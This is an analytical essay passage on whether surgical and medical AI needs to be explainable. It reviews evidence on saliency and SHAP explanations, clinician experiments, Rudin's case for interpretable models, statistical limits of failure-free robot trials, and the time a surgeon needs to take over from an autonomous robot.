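The reliability of these methods is still in doubt. In 2025, Nicolson and colleagues cited evidence that many saliency methods give explanations that do not depend on the underlying model. They also cited work in which explanations failed to expose spurious correlations, and in which saliency maps located medical abnormalities less well than networks designed for the purpose. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* cautions that post-hoc explanations, including those from SHAP and LIME (local interpretable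 model-agnostic explanations), approximate the model, do not describe causal mechanisms, and can be unstable. LIME fits a simple model to the black-box model's behaviour around a single prediction. Lopes and colleagues report that its results can change with the way the software perturbs the inputs.

Explanation methods can also disagree when each is calculated correctly. Occlusion removes one input at a time and records the drop in output. In the pneumonia example, removing A lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, and removing B lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5. Occlusion therefore credits A with 0.5 and B with 0.4, while SHAP gave them 0.4 and 0.3. The two methods measure different things about the same model, and a surgeon looking at a bar chart may not know which of them it shows.

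Small samples are another source of variation. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) applied SHAP to a model of recovery from diabetes after weight-loss surgery. Five clinicians gave the explanations average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions. The researchers warn that the ranking of the inputs may depend on which patients were in their small, single-hospital group, a problem the clinicians' ratings could not have revealed.

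Doctors tend to judge an explanation by how well it agrees with what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular clinicians strongly supported SHAP, though one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Many said the explanations matched their experience. Another clinician had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most and was pleased to see it ranked first.

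Judging explanations this way can reward unfaithful ones. If a model has learned something odd, an unfaithful explanation that resembles a textbook will look more correct than a faithful one. Some participants in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* complained that the variables in the explanations were not physiologically plausible. They could not tell from the explanations whether the model was faulty, the explanation was faulty, or the model had found a real pattern that doctors do not know about.

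### Experiments with clinicians

Even a faithful explanation helps a patient only if it leads to better decisions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023 to test this. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. About half saw only an AI model's predictions, and the others also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction.

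Each participant received some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from deliberately biased models. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. In such cases the heat map highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density, so an alert reader could have noticed the fault.

| Condition | Change from unaided accuracy of 73% (percentage points) |
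|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment did not establish a benefit, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. Inexperience may be part of the reason. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know models could be systematically biased, and that the researchers thought training or explanations in words might work better.

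Nicolson and colleagues found that the effect of explanations varied substantially between clinicians. They asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each clinician judged 65 images unaided, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images, and was built into the model rather than added afterwards, which removes one common source of unfaithfulness.

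The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 when explanations were added, but this further drop was not statistically significant. The explanations always came last, so practice might account for some of this further drop. Several participants did worse with explanations than without. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, clinical experience and prior views on AI did not predict who would benefit.

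Participants' confidence rose slightly when they saw the explanations, but their reliance on the model and stated trust in it did not change significantly. The model's estimates of fetal age were off by only 9.4 days on average, so participants would have done better by deferring to it more often. With explanations, they wrongly disregarded the model more than twice as often as they wrongly followed it. The task was unusual because clinicians do not normally estimate fetal age by eye. A surgeon identifying a bile duct has much more expertise to draw on when judging the model's output.

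Some experiments have found a clearer benefit. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports two randomised experiments, one with factory workers who inspected electronic products and one with radiologists who looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the model's score, while others also saw a heat map. The researchers concluded that the heat maps improved participants' performance.

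These results may be compatible. A lung lesion is visible in a definite place, so a radiologist can verify the model's answer by looking where the map points. A prediction driven by the patient's age can't be checked this way, because age has no single location in the image. When the map highlights bone in an elderly patient, the clinician has to work out how the bone affected the prediction and why that was a mistake. If so, a map could help a surgeon check whether a model has found the ureter, but would help much less with a prediction that the patient is likely to bleed.

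Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant selection in which explanations of incorrect predictions led clinicians to worse treatment decisions. Wysocki and colleagues (2022) found that health professionals generally welcomed explanations as a safety mechanism, but that explanations had negative effects associated with confirmation bias for a significant set of participants. A doctor who already leans towards a diagnosis can find support for it in almost any list of relevant factors. In the prescribing experiment, however, adding an explanation did not significantly increase adherence to the AI's suggestion.

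Whether explanations protect against dangerous advice is difficult to test fairly. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care physicians. For each patient scenario, the explanation was the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not have detected unsafe advice from a difference between the explanations, as they might with a faithful explanation of a real model's error. The unsafe recommendations were also deliberately extreme, and doctors might find borderline ones harder to reject.

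Some explanation methods may help clinicians more than others. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several, example-based and concept-based explanations were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Saliency maps and similar methods more often improved opinions, and their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

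### What surgeons prefer to see

Surgeons seem to prefer a different kind of information. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines anatomy during the removal of pituitary tumours, which lie close to vital nerves and blood vessels. The surgeons rated five possible additions to the outlines on a five-point scale.

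| Display | What it shows | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the model is at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | A percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene resembles the training data | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | The regions that influenced the model | 3.62 |

The surgeons did not rank saliency maps or nearest neighbours significantly higher than plain outlines with no explanation. They preferred certainty maps and scores, which help a surgeon judge how far to trust the model but do not show how it identified anything. These can also be wrong, since a model may give a high certainty score to a mistake about anatomy that was rare in its training data.

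The survey measured only opinion, and Khan and colleagues say the effect of such displays on surgical decisions is unknown. The researchers drew the displays with ordinary graphics software and made up plausible values, so the survey could not test whether real displays mislead surgeons. Clinicians' opinions also may not show whether explanations help them. In the experiment on fetal age, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful were those whose estimates improved, but Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on prescribing, which found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

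How an explanation is presented can matter more than the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared occlusion with SHAP among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted occlusion more. When the researchers took format into account, most of that advantage disappeared, and what remained seemed to reflect a preference for text over charts. A manufacturer could therefore raise doctors' trust by rewording an explanation without making it more faithful to the model.

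### Explaining a stream of movements

Almost all of this evidence concerns one image or one prediction at a time. Khan and colleagues showed their surgeons a single still frame. They note that surgical video is harder for AI to analyse because the viewpoint shifts quickly, the lighting varies and structures block one another from view. Lopes and colleagues write that most explanation methods are designed for one kind of input, but an operation produces video, sensor readings and data on instrument movements at the same time.

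Grad-CAM is also harder to apply to a robot's output, because it needs a single number *y* to explain. An image classifier has an obvious one, the score for its answer, but the low-level model in SRT-H outputs about two seconds of motion. Someone would have to choose whether to explain the height of the left gripper half a second from now, its sideways position a second later, or the closing of the scissors. Each choice could produce a different map, and the robot would already have moved before anyone had compared them.

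Such a map would also cover only the current images. If a robot cuts the wrong tube, the mistake may have begun several seconds earlier, when the high-level model chose the wrong task or an arm drifted to one side. A map for the moment of cutting could correctly highlight the tube between the blades without showing how it got there.

Lopes and colleagues are more hopeful, claiming that overlays on the surgical video let surgeons understand why instruments target particular anatomy and why a robot proposes an action. That depends on the robot's design. STAR computes its stitches from the positions of its markers, so displaying those positions shows surgeons part of the actual reason for the movement and lets them see a misplaced marker. SRT-H has no such positions to display. Developers could add a second network that outlines the duct, but the outline might be accurate even when the policy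 controlling the robot bases its movements on something else.

There are methods made for policies in particular. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and many versions estimate a Q-value for each possible action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

This is the expected total reward if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and then continues with its policy. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A screen could display these values as the robot works, so that an observer sees which actions are rated highly, but not why.

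*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which participants watched videos of three simulated robots carrying supplies across a field of rolling boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically, but one gave reasons for its actions in plain language, another used plain language but gave no reasons, and the third showed only Q-values. Nobody told the participants what these numbers were or which action each belonged to.

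People with a background in AI found the robot with the numbers the hardest to understand but still rated it as more intelligent. Some expected to be able to use the numbers later, though they could not yet make sense of them. People without that background thought the robot was intelligent because they could not understand the numbers. These effects did not require any intent to deceive. The participants were not surgeons and nobody's safety was at stake, but the result is a reason to test a robot's display on its users before assuming that more information will make them more careful.

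Q-values are unavailable for a policy like SRT-H's, which learned to copy demonstrations and never estimated a reward. Its developers could instead run counterfactual tests on recorded images, such as shifting the picture sideways and checking whether the planned movement still heads for the tubes. If it headed for where the tubes usually are, that would be direct evidence of the shortcut, which developers cannot identify from the weights. Such a test explains a tendency of the policy rather than a single movement, and developers would have to run it before the operation.

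During the operation, a version of the scene similarity score might be more useful than an explanation of each movement, because it could warn the surgeon that the current view is unlike the training recordings. But a view can closely match the recordings in colour, lighting and camera angle even when the artery lies where the duct should be. A high score would then falsely reassure the surgeon, so developers would need to test the score on unusual anatomy as well as unusual images.

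## Whether a surgical device must be explainable

Post-hoc explanations are unreliable, which raises the question of whether surgical devices should have to provide them. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on medical AI and found no consensus and no trend toward one. Some writers want explanations because they expect them to build trust. Others want designers to replace black-box models with interpretable ones. A third group would accept a black-box model that had performed well enough in tests.

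### Explanations as a source of trust

O'Sullivan and colleagues called explainable AI "urgently needed" in robotics. They expect it to raise trust among surgeons and patients, and they think it could help with teaching. Their more practical reason is that people who understand a machine's decision can improve the machine.

The practical reason is the better one. Patients benefit when surgeons trust reliable devices and distrust unreliable ones. An explanation that raised trust in both would do harm, as explanations of wrong advice have done in some experiments. O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that what earns trust is partly an empirical question, and one hospital system has earned it by means other than explanation.

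In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool they helped develop and introduce at Duke University's hospital. It estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous inflammatory response to infection. The team gave interpretability a low priority, partly because doctors disagree about how to define sepsis and do not fully understand how it develops, so there was no agreed medical account for an explanation to match. The team relied instead on thorough documentation, tests on the hospital's own patients and close work with the staff.

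Sendak and colleagues compare the tool to a laboratory test. Doctors know how often a blood test misses a disease or raises a false alarm, but many cannot explain how it works, and they rely on regulators to keep it dependable.

The comparison weakens the argument from trust, but it does not apply easily to a robot. When Sepsis Watch flags a patient, a nurse telephones the doctor, who decides whether to treat, so the doctor can catch a false alarm before it affects the patient. If a robot mistakes an artery for a duct, the only comparable safeguard is a surgeon who notices before it cuts.

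### Interpretable models in place of explained ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to post-hoc explanation on principle. If an explanation matched a black-box model exactly, she argues, it would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its users do not know where. When something goes wrong, engineers must troubleshoot two models instead of one.

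She would have developers build the restriction into training. For models made of if-then rules, one version searches a family *F* of possible models for the one that minimises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*f* misclassifies example *i*] + λ × size(*f*)

The first term is the share of the *n* training examples that the model *f* gets wrong. The second is a penalty for length, where size means the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The result is short enough to read, although finding it can take a lot of computation.

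Rudin rejects many researchers' assumption that such restrictions reduce accuracy, at least for structured data, meaning tables of facts that already have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced.

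Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. The example is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against neural networks.

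Surgical robots work mostly from images, and Rudin's claim is more modest for image data. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she maintains that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. One form is case-based reasoning, in which the model compares an image with stored examples. Nicolson and colleagues tested a model of this kind that estimates fetal age. Its explanations did not significantly improve the clinicians' estimates, so even faithful explanations may not help users.

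Blackman and Veerapen reply to her with an argument from optimisation. Let *F* be all possible models for a task, *I* the explainable ones among them, and *L*(*f*) the error of model *f*. Then

min *L*(*f*) over *I* ≥ min *L*(*f*) over *F*

because the best model in a smaller set cannot beat the best model in a larger set that contains it. A demand for explainability, they conclude, carries a performance cost that may be zero but cannot be negative.

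The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, which is what Rudin disputes. It also concerns the best model that could exist. Developers choose the model that looks best on limited data, so a restriction that excludes implausible candidates can leave them with a better one. Blackman and Veerapen attribute such cases to particular implementations and point out that developers can detect overfitting by holding back some data for testing. But hospitals buy particular implementations, and held-back data from the same hospital as the training data has the same quirks. Rudin cites a network that read chest X-rays partly by picking up the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Relying on that word would have improved the network's score in a test on more images from that machine.

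In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra doubts that interpretable models can keep up with deep learning in the long run. Designers have to build human understanding of a problem into interpretable models, so progress depends on how fast that understanding grows. Deep learning improves with data and computing power, which have grown much faster. The argument is strongest for tasks such as image classification, where people recognise things without being able to state the rules they use.

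### Fiazza and Fiorini's design principles

Fiazza and Fiorini (2021), in *Design for Interpretability*, extend the case for interpretable models to surgical robotics, starting with certification. Existing safety standards deal mainly with physical contact between robot and person, for which engineers can set limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature. When a robot makes medical decisions, someone also needs to certify those decisions, and Fiazza and Fiorini propose six principles to make that possible.

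Designers should plan for certification from the start. They usually build a robot that does its job and then add safeguards against a list of hazards. This approach can miss faults caused by how the parts work together.

Designers should also keep safety separate from responsibility. If rules accept a doctor's decisions by default but require proof for a machine's, they encourage manufacturers to hand decisions to a surgeon who may have no better information than the robot. This gives a court someone to hold responsible but doesn't improve the decision.

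Under the third principle, the surgeon supports the robot temporarily. The surgeon does whatever the robot cannot yet do well, watches for problems and can switch to conventional surgery if necessary. As the robot improves, designers transfer more decisions to it.

The fourth principle is to renounce black-box approaches. Fiazza and Fiorini reject training an opaque network and examining it afterwards. They prefer to restrict neural networks to "interpretable primitives", building blocks whose meaning a person already knows. For suturing, these might be the depth of a stitch, its distance from the last one and the tension of the thread. A network limited to combining such quantities might still produce a poor stitch, but an engineer could see which of them had led to it. Black-box models may still help during development.

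Fifth, designers should use this interpretability to assign responsibility. They can divide the work between surgeon and robot with an assume-guarantee contract, in which one side promises a result as long as the other meets stated conditions. A contract for STAR might require the robot to place stitches 3 mm apart between the surgeon's marks, provided the surgeon suspends the bowel in the right region and marks its corners correctly. If the marks were right but a gap measured 6 mm, the fault would be on the robot's side, and developers and certification officers would share responsibility.

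The last principle is that the user should correct the robot only when it breaks the contract. Fiazza and Fiorini reason that users often lack the data to judge the machine's choices and should not be given a duty they cannot fulfil. This is the least convincing of the six principles, because a contract covers only the situations its writers foresaw. If a robot places a clip where the contract allows, but the surgeon can see that it is the wrong tube, the surgeon should stop the robot.

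A certifier would then make at least four checks:

- For every error condition, people can know in advance which default behaviour the robot will fall back on.
- The robot has recovery plans for rare but foreseeable events, and it logs the data needed to adjust them in time.
- Methods based on explicit models and medical knowledge independently check conclusions that the robot reached from data.
- Audit logs allow investigators to reconstruct the robot's decisions and what it told the user.

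The third check makes the ban on black-box models less strict than it first appears, because a robot could still learn from data as long as something readable checked the result. For SRT-H, separate software could keep the scissors locked until it had confirmed three closed clips on the tube. The policy would remain opaque, but an engineer could read and test the rule guarding against one of its most dangerous errors.

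### Interpretable control on soft tissue

Fiazza and Fiorini propose a design philosophy but report no experiments, so their paper cannot show that a robot built this way would operate as well as one with a learned policy. No study seems to have compared the two kinds of robot on the same soft-tissue task.

The closest comparison between interpretable and learned robots is in suturing. STAR, which follows a readable plan, has results that look better than those of the learned model GR00T-H, but the tasks and definitions of success differ, and STAR had a motorised suturing tool and an operator who corrected its misses. For clipping and cutting, no interpretable robot has a published result to compare with SRT-H's.

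Interpretable control is difficult with soft tissue because the tissue changes shape. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the cut, so a robot can mill it to a plan made in advance. STAR can update its plan when the bowel shifts, but only because a surgeon has attached markers. Without them, it would probably have to base its plan on the output of a neural network.

A realistic interpretable robot would therefore combine opaque recognition with readable decisions, as the camera robot by Gao and colleagues does. Such a robot could outline the duct on a screen before moving toward it. The surgeon could compare the outline with the anatomy in view, but would not know why the network had drawn it there. The robot could also act only on what its designers chose to name. A learned policy might respond to something they left out, such as the way tissue stretches just before it tears, though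 nobody has measured how much this would help.

Rudin proposes two rules that would force developers to find out whether an interpretable model can match a black box. The stronger would forbid a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger rule would have little effect on surgical robots at present, since nobody knows whether an interpretable model can perform equally well. The weaker rule would require developers to make that comparison, but a second way of controlling a robot could take years to develop, whereas running a second algorithm on a table of patient data takes little work.

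### Relying on tested performance

The third position is that good test results can justify using a device nobody understands. Blackman and Veerapen identify London, who published an essay on the subject in 2019, as its most prominent supporter. Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that thorough validation is a more direct route to safe AI than explanations of individual decisions.

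The best argument against requiring explainability is that medicine already relies on treatments that doctors don't fully understand. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood and paracetamol for pain without fully knowing how either drug works, and surgeons perform gastric bypass for obesity although its mechanism is only partly understood. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, and London points out that only clinical trials showed the theory to be false. A rule that favoured understandable models over more accurate ones could likewise lead to deaths.

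One reply, which Blackman and Veerapen quote, is that drug results transfer to new settings better than machine-learning results do. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but it could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a fault in the model and its training data, which developers can reveal by disclosing how they built and tested the model. An explainable model can also fail in a new hospital. They add that doctors can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they do with participants in drug trials.

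That comparison is harder in surgery. A doctor knows a patient's age before prescribing a drug, but a surgeon may discover a branching artery only after the operation has begun. The surgeon could not tell from a list of the patients in the training data whether the robot could handle it.

Critics also object that an accurate model does not always improve patients' health, because doctors may respond badly to its advice. This objection is weaker for an autonomous robot than for a diagnostic program, because the robot carries out its own decisions and a trial can count leaks and injuries directly.

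A model can score well and still be dangerous. In another case, researchers found that a model predicting the severity of pneumonia treated asthma as protective, because patients with asthma had done well after hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. The model was right about outcomes under existing practice, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. London replies that a model with fuller information about treatment would have learned that asthma is dangerous. Someone still has to notice that the information is missing, and reading the model is one way to do so.

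Blackman and Veerapen mostly agree with those who put performance ahead of explainability. They argue that a doctor can weigh a black-box model's output against other information when it is available. Without such information, the doctor could not judge an explanation either, and would have to rely on the model's test record anyway. They conclude that the published arguments do not make explainability necessary, but they make an exception for autonomous black-box models, which they think European fundamental rights and procedural fairness rule out.

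The fairness argument comes largely from a different kind of decision. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda and colleagues (2022) made it for allocating scarce medical resources, where people who lose out may want to see the reasons and challenge them. An anaesthetised patient cannot challenge a surgical device's movements as it operates. The better reason for treating autonomous models differently in surgery is that nobody can reverse a cut.

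Supervised autonomy falls between the two uses that Blackman and Veerapen discuss. Besides the model's output, the surgeon has a view of the anatomy, but needs time to use it. A black-box model that proposes where to place a clip and waits for approval is close to the use they accept. A policy that clips and cuts on its own is closer to the use they reject, even though a surgeon is watching.

Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, takes a middle position that combines thorough validation in real clinical settings with explanations that are incomplete but useful enough for doctor and patient to decide together. This approach suits choosing an operation better than performing it, because the patient is asleep during surgery and cannot share in decisions.

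### What failure-free trials can show

If test results are to replace understanding, there have to be enough of them. SRT-H's eight successes in eight procedures sound convincing, but the calculation is sobering. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a streak only 5% of the time:

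(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight runs, *p* is about 0.31. The robot might fail almost never, or it might fail in three procedures out of ten.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Counting tasks instead of procedures does not lower the limit on the failure rate per procedure. Eight procedures of 17 tasks make 136 successful tasks, which limits the failure rate per task to about 2.2%. But a robot that failed 2.2% of its tasks would fail at least once in about 31% of 17-task procedures, which is the same limit that counting procedures gives.

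Suppose surgeons seriously injured a patient in 3 out of every 1,000 operations of some kind. A robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that its rate was no higher. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operations with no serious injuries, or about 4,700 with one. If the manufacturer then retrains the model, the earlier operations no longer count in full, because they tested a different policy.

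These figures also hold only if the test cases resemble the patients the robot will treat. SRT-H's developers left out organs with unusual anatomy, so even 3,000 perfect runs on other organs would leave the robot's failure rate on unusual ones unknown.

Fiazza and Fiorini complain that the error allowed to a machine is sometimes orders of magnitude lower than the error allowed to a person. The complaint is partly fair, since hospitals do not ask a new surgeon for 3,000 flawless operations. But a surgeon who is unsure can stop and ask a colleague, and one surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, while a fault in a robot's policy is present in every hospital that uses the same version.

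Interpretable design can reduce the testing a device needs. If a readable rule keeps the scissors locked until three clips are closed, engineers can examine the rule and try to make it fail in bench tests. The trials then need to show only that the sensors reliably detect a closed clip. If a learned policy controls the whole device, almost all the evidence has to come from complete runs of the procedure.

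### Averages that hide harm

A trial large enough to show how well a robot performs on average may still miss a group of patients whom the robot harms. O'Sullivan and colleagues ask what should happen if an autonomous system performs better in most cases but hurts some patients who would have been safer with a surgeon. For example, surgeons might have a complication rate of 4%, while a robot has a rate of 2% for nine in ten patients but 10% for the rest.

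| Patients | Surgeon | Robot | Change per 10,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 4% | 2% | 180 fewer complications |
| One in ten | 4% | 10% | 60 more complications |
| All | 4% | 2.8% | 120 fewer complications |

The average complication rate improves to 2.8%, so a trial that reported only the average would favour the robot. Even researchers who looked for the harm might not detect it. In a trial of 200 robotic operations, about 20 patients would belong to the smaller group. At a 10% complication rate, there is a 39% chance that at most one of them would have a complication, and surgeons would average 0.8 complications in a group of that size.

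According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, engineers tend to accept some unexplained failures in a system that outperforms people on average, and may consider this ethically justified because it reduces total harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues suspect that the culture and law of medicine make this less acceptable in surgery. A surgeon has a duty to each patient, and a patient harmed by a failure gains nothing from other patients' better results.

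Hospitals could avoid this trade if they could identify the tenth patient in advance. If surgeons operated on that group and the robot on everyone else, the overall rate would fall to 2.2%, better than either could achieve alone. Analysing results by subgroup can find such patients, but only if someone thinks to record the feature they share. A robot that displays where it has located the duct lets testers look for the kinds of anatomy in which the location is wrong. If the robot outputs only movements, testers have to infer the shared feature from the injuries.

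## Supervising a device during an operation

Testing alone can rarely show that a surgical robot is safe, so hospitals would rely on a surgeon to catch the errors that testing missed. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a surgeon watches and can stop it or take over. This puts into practice the "doctor-in-the-loop" that O'Sullivan and colleagues recommended. Supervision protects the patient only if the surgeon can act before the instrument does damage.

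### What the surgeon has to do

Suppose SRT-H is moving a clip applier toward one of the two tubes attached to the gallbladder. If the instrument goes off course, the surgeon has to notice, judge whether that is an error, decide what to do, take control, and correct the problem. Opacity makes each of these steps harder.

To notice a deviation, the surgeon needs to know what movement to expect. STAR displays its line of stitches in advance, so a needle heading anywhere else stands out. SRT-H displays no such plan, and other software would have to draw even SRT-H's next two seconds of motion on the screen. A surgeon could ask a human trainee which tube comes next. With SRT-H and no drawing, an instrument drifting toward the wrong tube looks the same as one taking an indirect route to the right tube, so the surgeon sees the error only once it has begun.

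SRT-H moved more smoothly and directly than the expert surgeon it was compared with, so a supervisor would often see it make unfamiliar but safe movements. Singh and colleagues point out that clinicians cannot tell whether a black-box model has accounted for details such as a patient's unusual anatomy, so they are unsure when to override it.

Deciding whether to intervene is also harder when the robot may correct its own mistakes. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, and all eight procedures succeeded. Intervening at every mistake would have interrupted each procedure about six times unnecessarily, but a surgeon who had learned to wait for corrections would also wait when none came.

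*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* expects scrub nurses to supervise some assistive robots, and warns that an AI model's decisions could make it unclear who is in charge. A nurse who sees a robot's arm drifting needs to know in advance whether to press the stop button or tell the surgeon.

Even after a successful takeover, the surgeon may need time to adjust. Stanford Bio-X describes a test-track experiment in which 22 drivers took over from an automated car. Their steering took a while to settle when conditions such as speed had changed since they last steered. A surgeon who takes over a robotic arm starts with a grip on tissue that they did not choose by feel, at a tension they may not be able to sense. The surgeon also has to work out what the robot has already finished, including whether the last clip closed.

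### A time budget

Simple arithmetic shows how little time there may be. The following figures are illustrative, not measurements of any robot. An instrument moving at speed *v* covers a distance

*D* = *v* × *T*

in the time *T* that the surgeon needs to respond. At 10 mm per second, an instrument reaches a blood vessel 5 mm away in half a second. If the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to take over, the warning has to come while the instrument is still 15 mm from the vessel. If the surgeon spends another second working out whether the movement is a mistake, the distance grows to 25 mm.

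No study seems to have measured how long a surgeon takes to regain control from an autonomous robot. The closest published times in robotic surgery come from other emergencies. In a simulation of cardiac arrest, *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* found that the team took 20.8 seconds on average to undock a da Vinci from the patient and 41.0 seconds to undock another robot. These times matter if the surgeon has to abandon the robot altogether, but stopping the arm with a pedal or button takes far less time.

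Many more measurements come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Urgency generally made drivers faster, while demanding side tasks made them slower. Even the shortest mean is longer than the half second in the example.

*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving experiment that used surgical equipment. The researchers attached a steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci console and connected it to a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers typed text messages with their heads outside the console while the simulated car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds an alarm sounded, and they had to take over. Sometimes a pedestrian had stepped into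 the road, and sometimes the alarm was false.

The alarm came three seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. Drivers first touched the controls after an average of 2.7 seconds in runs without a collision and 2.82 seconds in runs with one, so most of the warning time had passed before they acted. The difference between the averages was not significant, and takeover speed did not predict who crashed.

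Awareness of the surroundings may have mattered more. Levendovics and colleagues measured it with questions about the scene, such as where the road turned and whether another car was coming. The link between higher scores and fewer collisions was statistically significant in the last two of the four scenarios, but not across all the runs. With 15 participants, this result is only suggestive, though it fits the problem in surgery, where a surgeon can take the controls quickly and still not know which way to move.

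The experiment doesn't show whether surgeons would be faster or slower than the drivers. A surgeon watching the screen has an advantage over a driver who is texting, but the drivers had an alarm, and a robot that has mistaken an artery for a duct may not sound one.

The table shows how far an instrument would travel during some of these response times.

| Response time | Basis | Distance at 10 mm/s | Distance at 2 mm/s |
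|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s | Fastest study mean in the driving review | 6.9 mm | 1.4 mm |
| 1.5 s | Assumed for the example | 15 mm | 3 mm |
| 2.7 s | Drivers at the da Vinci console, runs without a collision | 27 mm | 5.4 mm |
| 19.79 s | Slowest study mean in the driving review | 198 mm | 40 mm |

The average response time is a poor basis for a safety margin, since half the responses or more may be slower. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. The researchers recommended designing for this range instead of the average. A surgical robot would likewise need a margin long enough for a tired surgeon who responds slowly.

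### Attention, trust and skill

Supervisors also become less attentive when little happens. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* says it is widely accepted that people supervise highly automated systems poorly because their minds drift from a task that doesn't need constant interaction. Frequent failures keep a surgeon alert, but as a robot improves, the surgeon sees fewer errors and may be less prepared for the next one.

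A second difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. People may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, advice from biased models made hospital clinicians markedly less accurate at diagnosis. For a surgeon watching a robot, the greater danger is probably missing a problem that the robot does not flag, which the experiment did not test.

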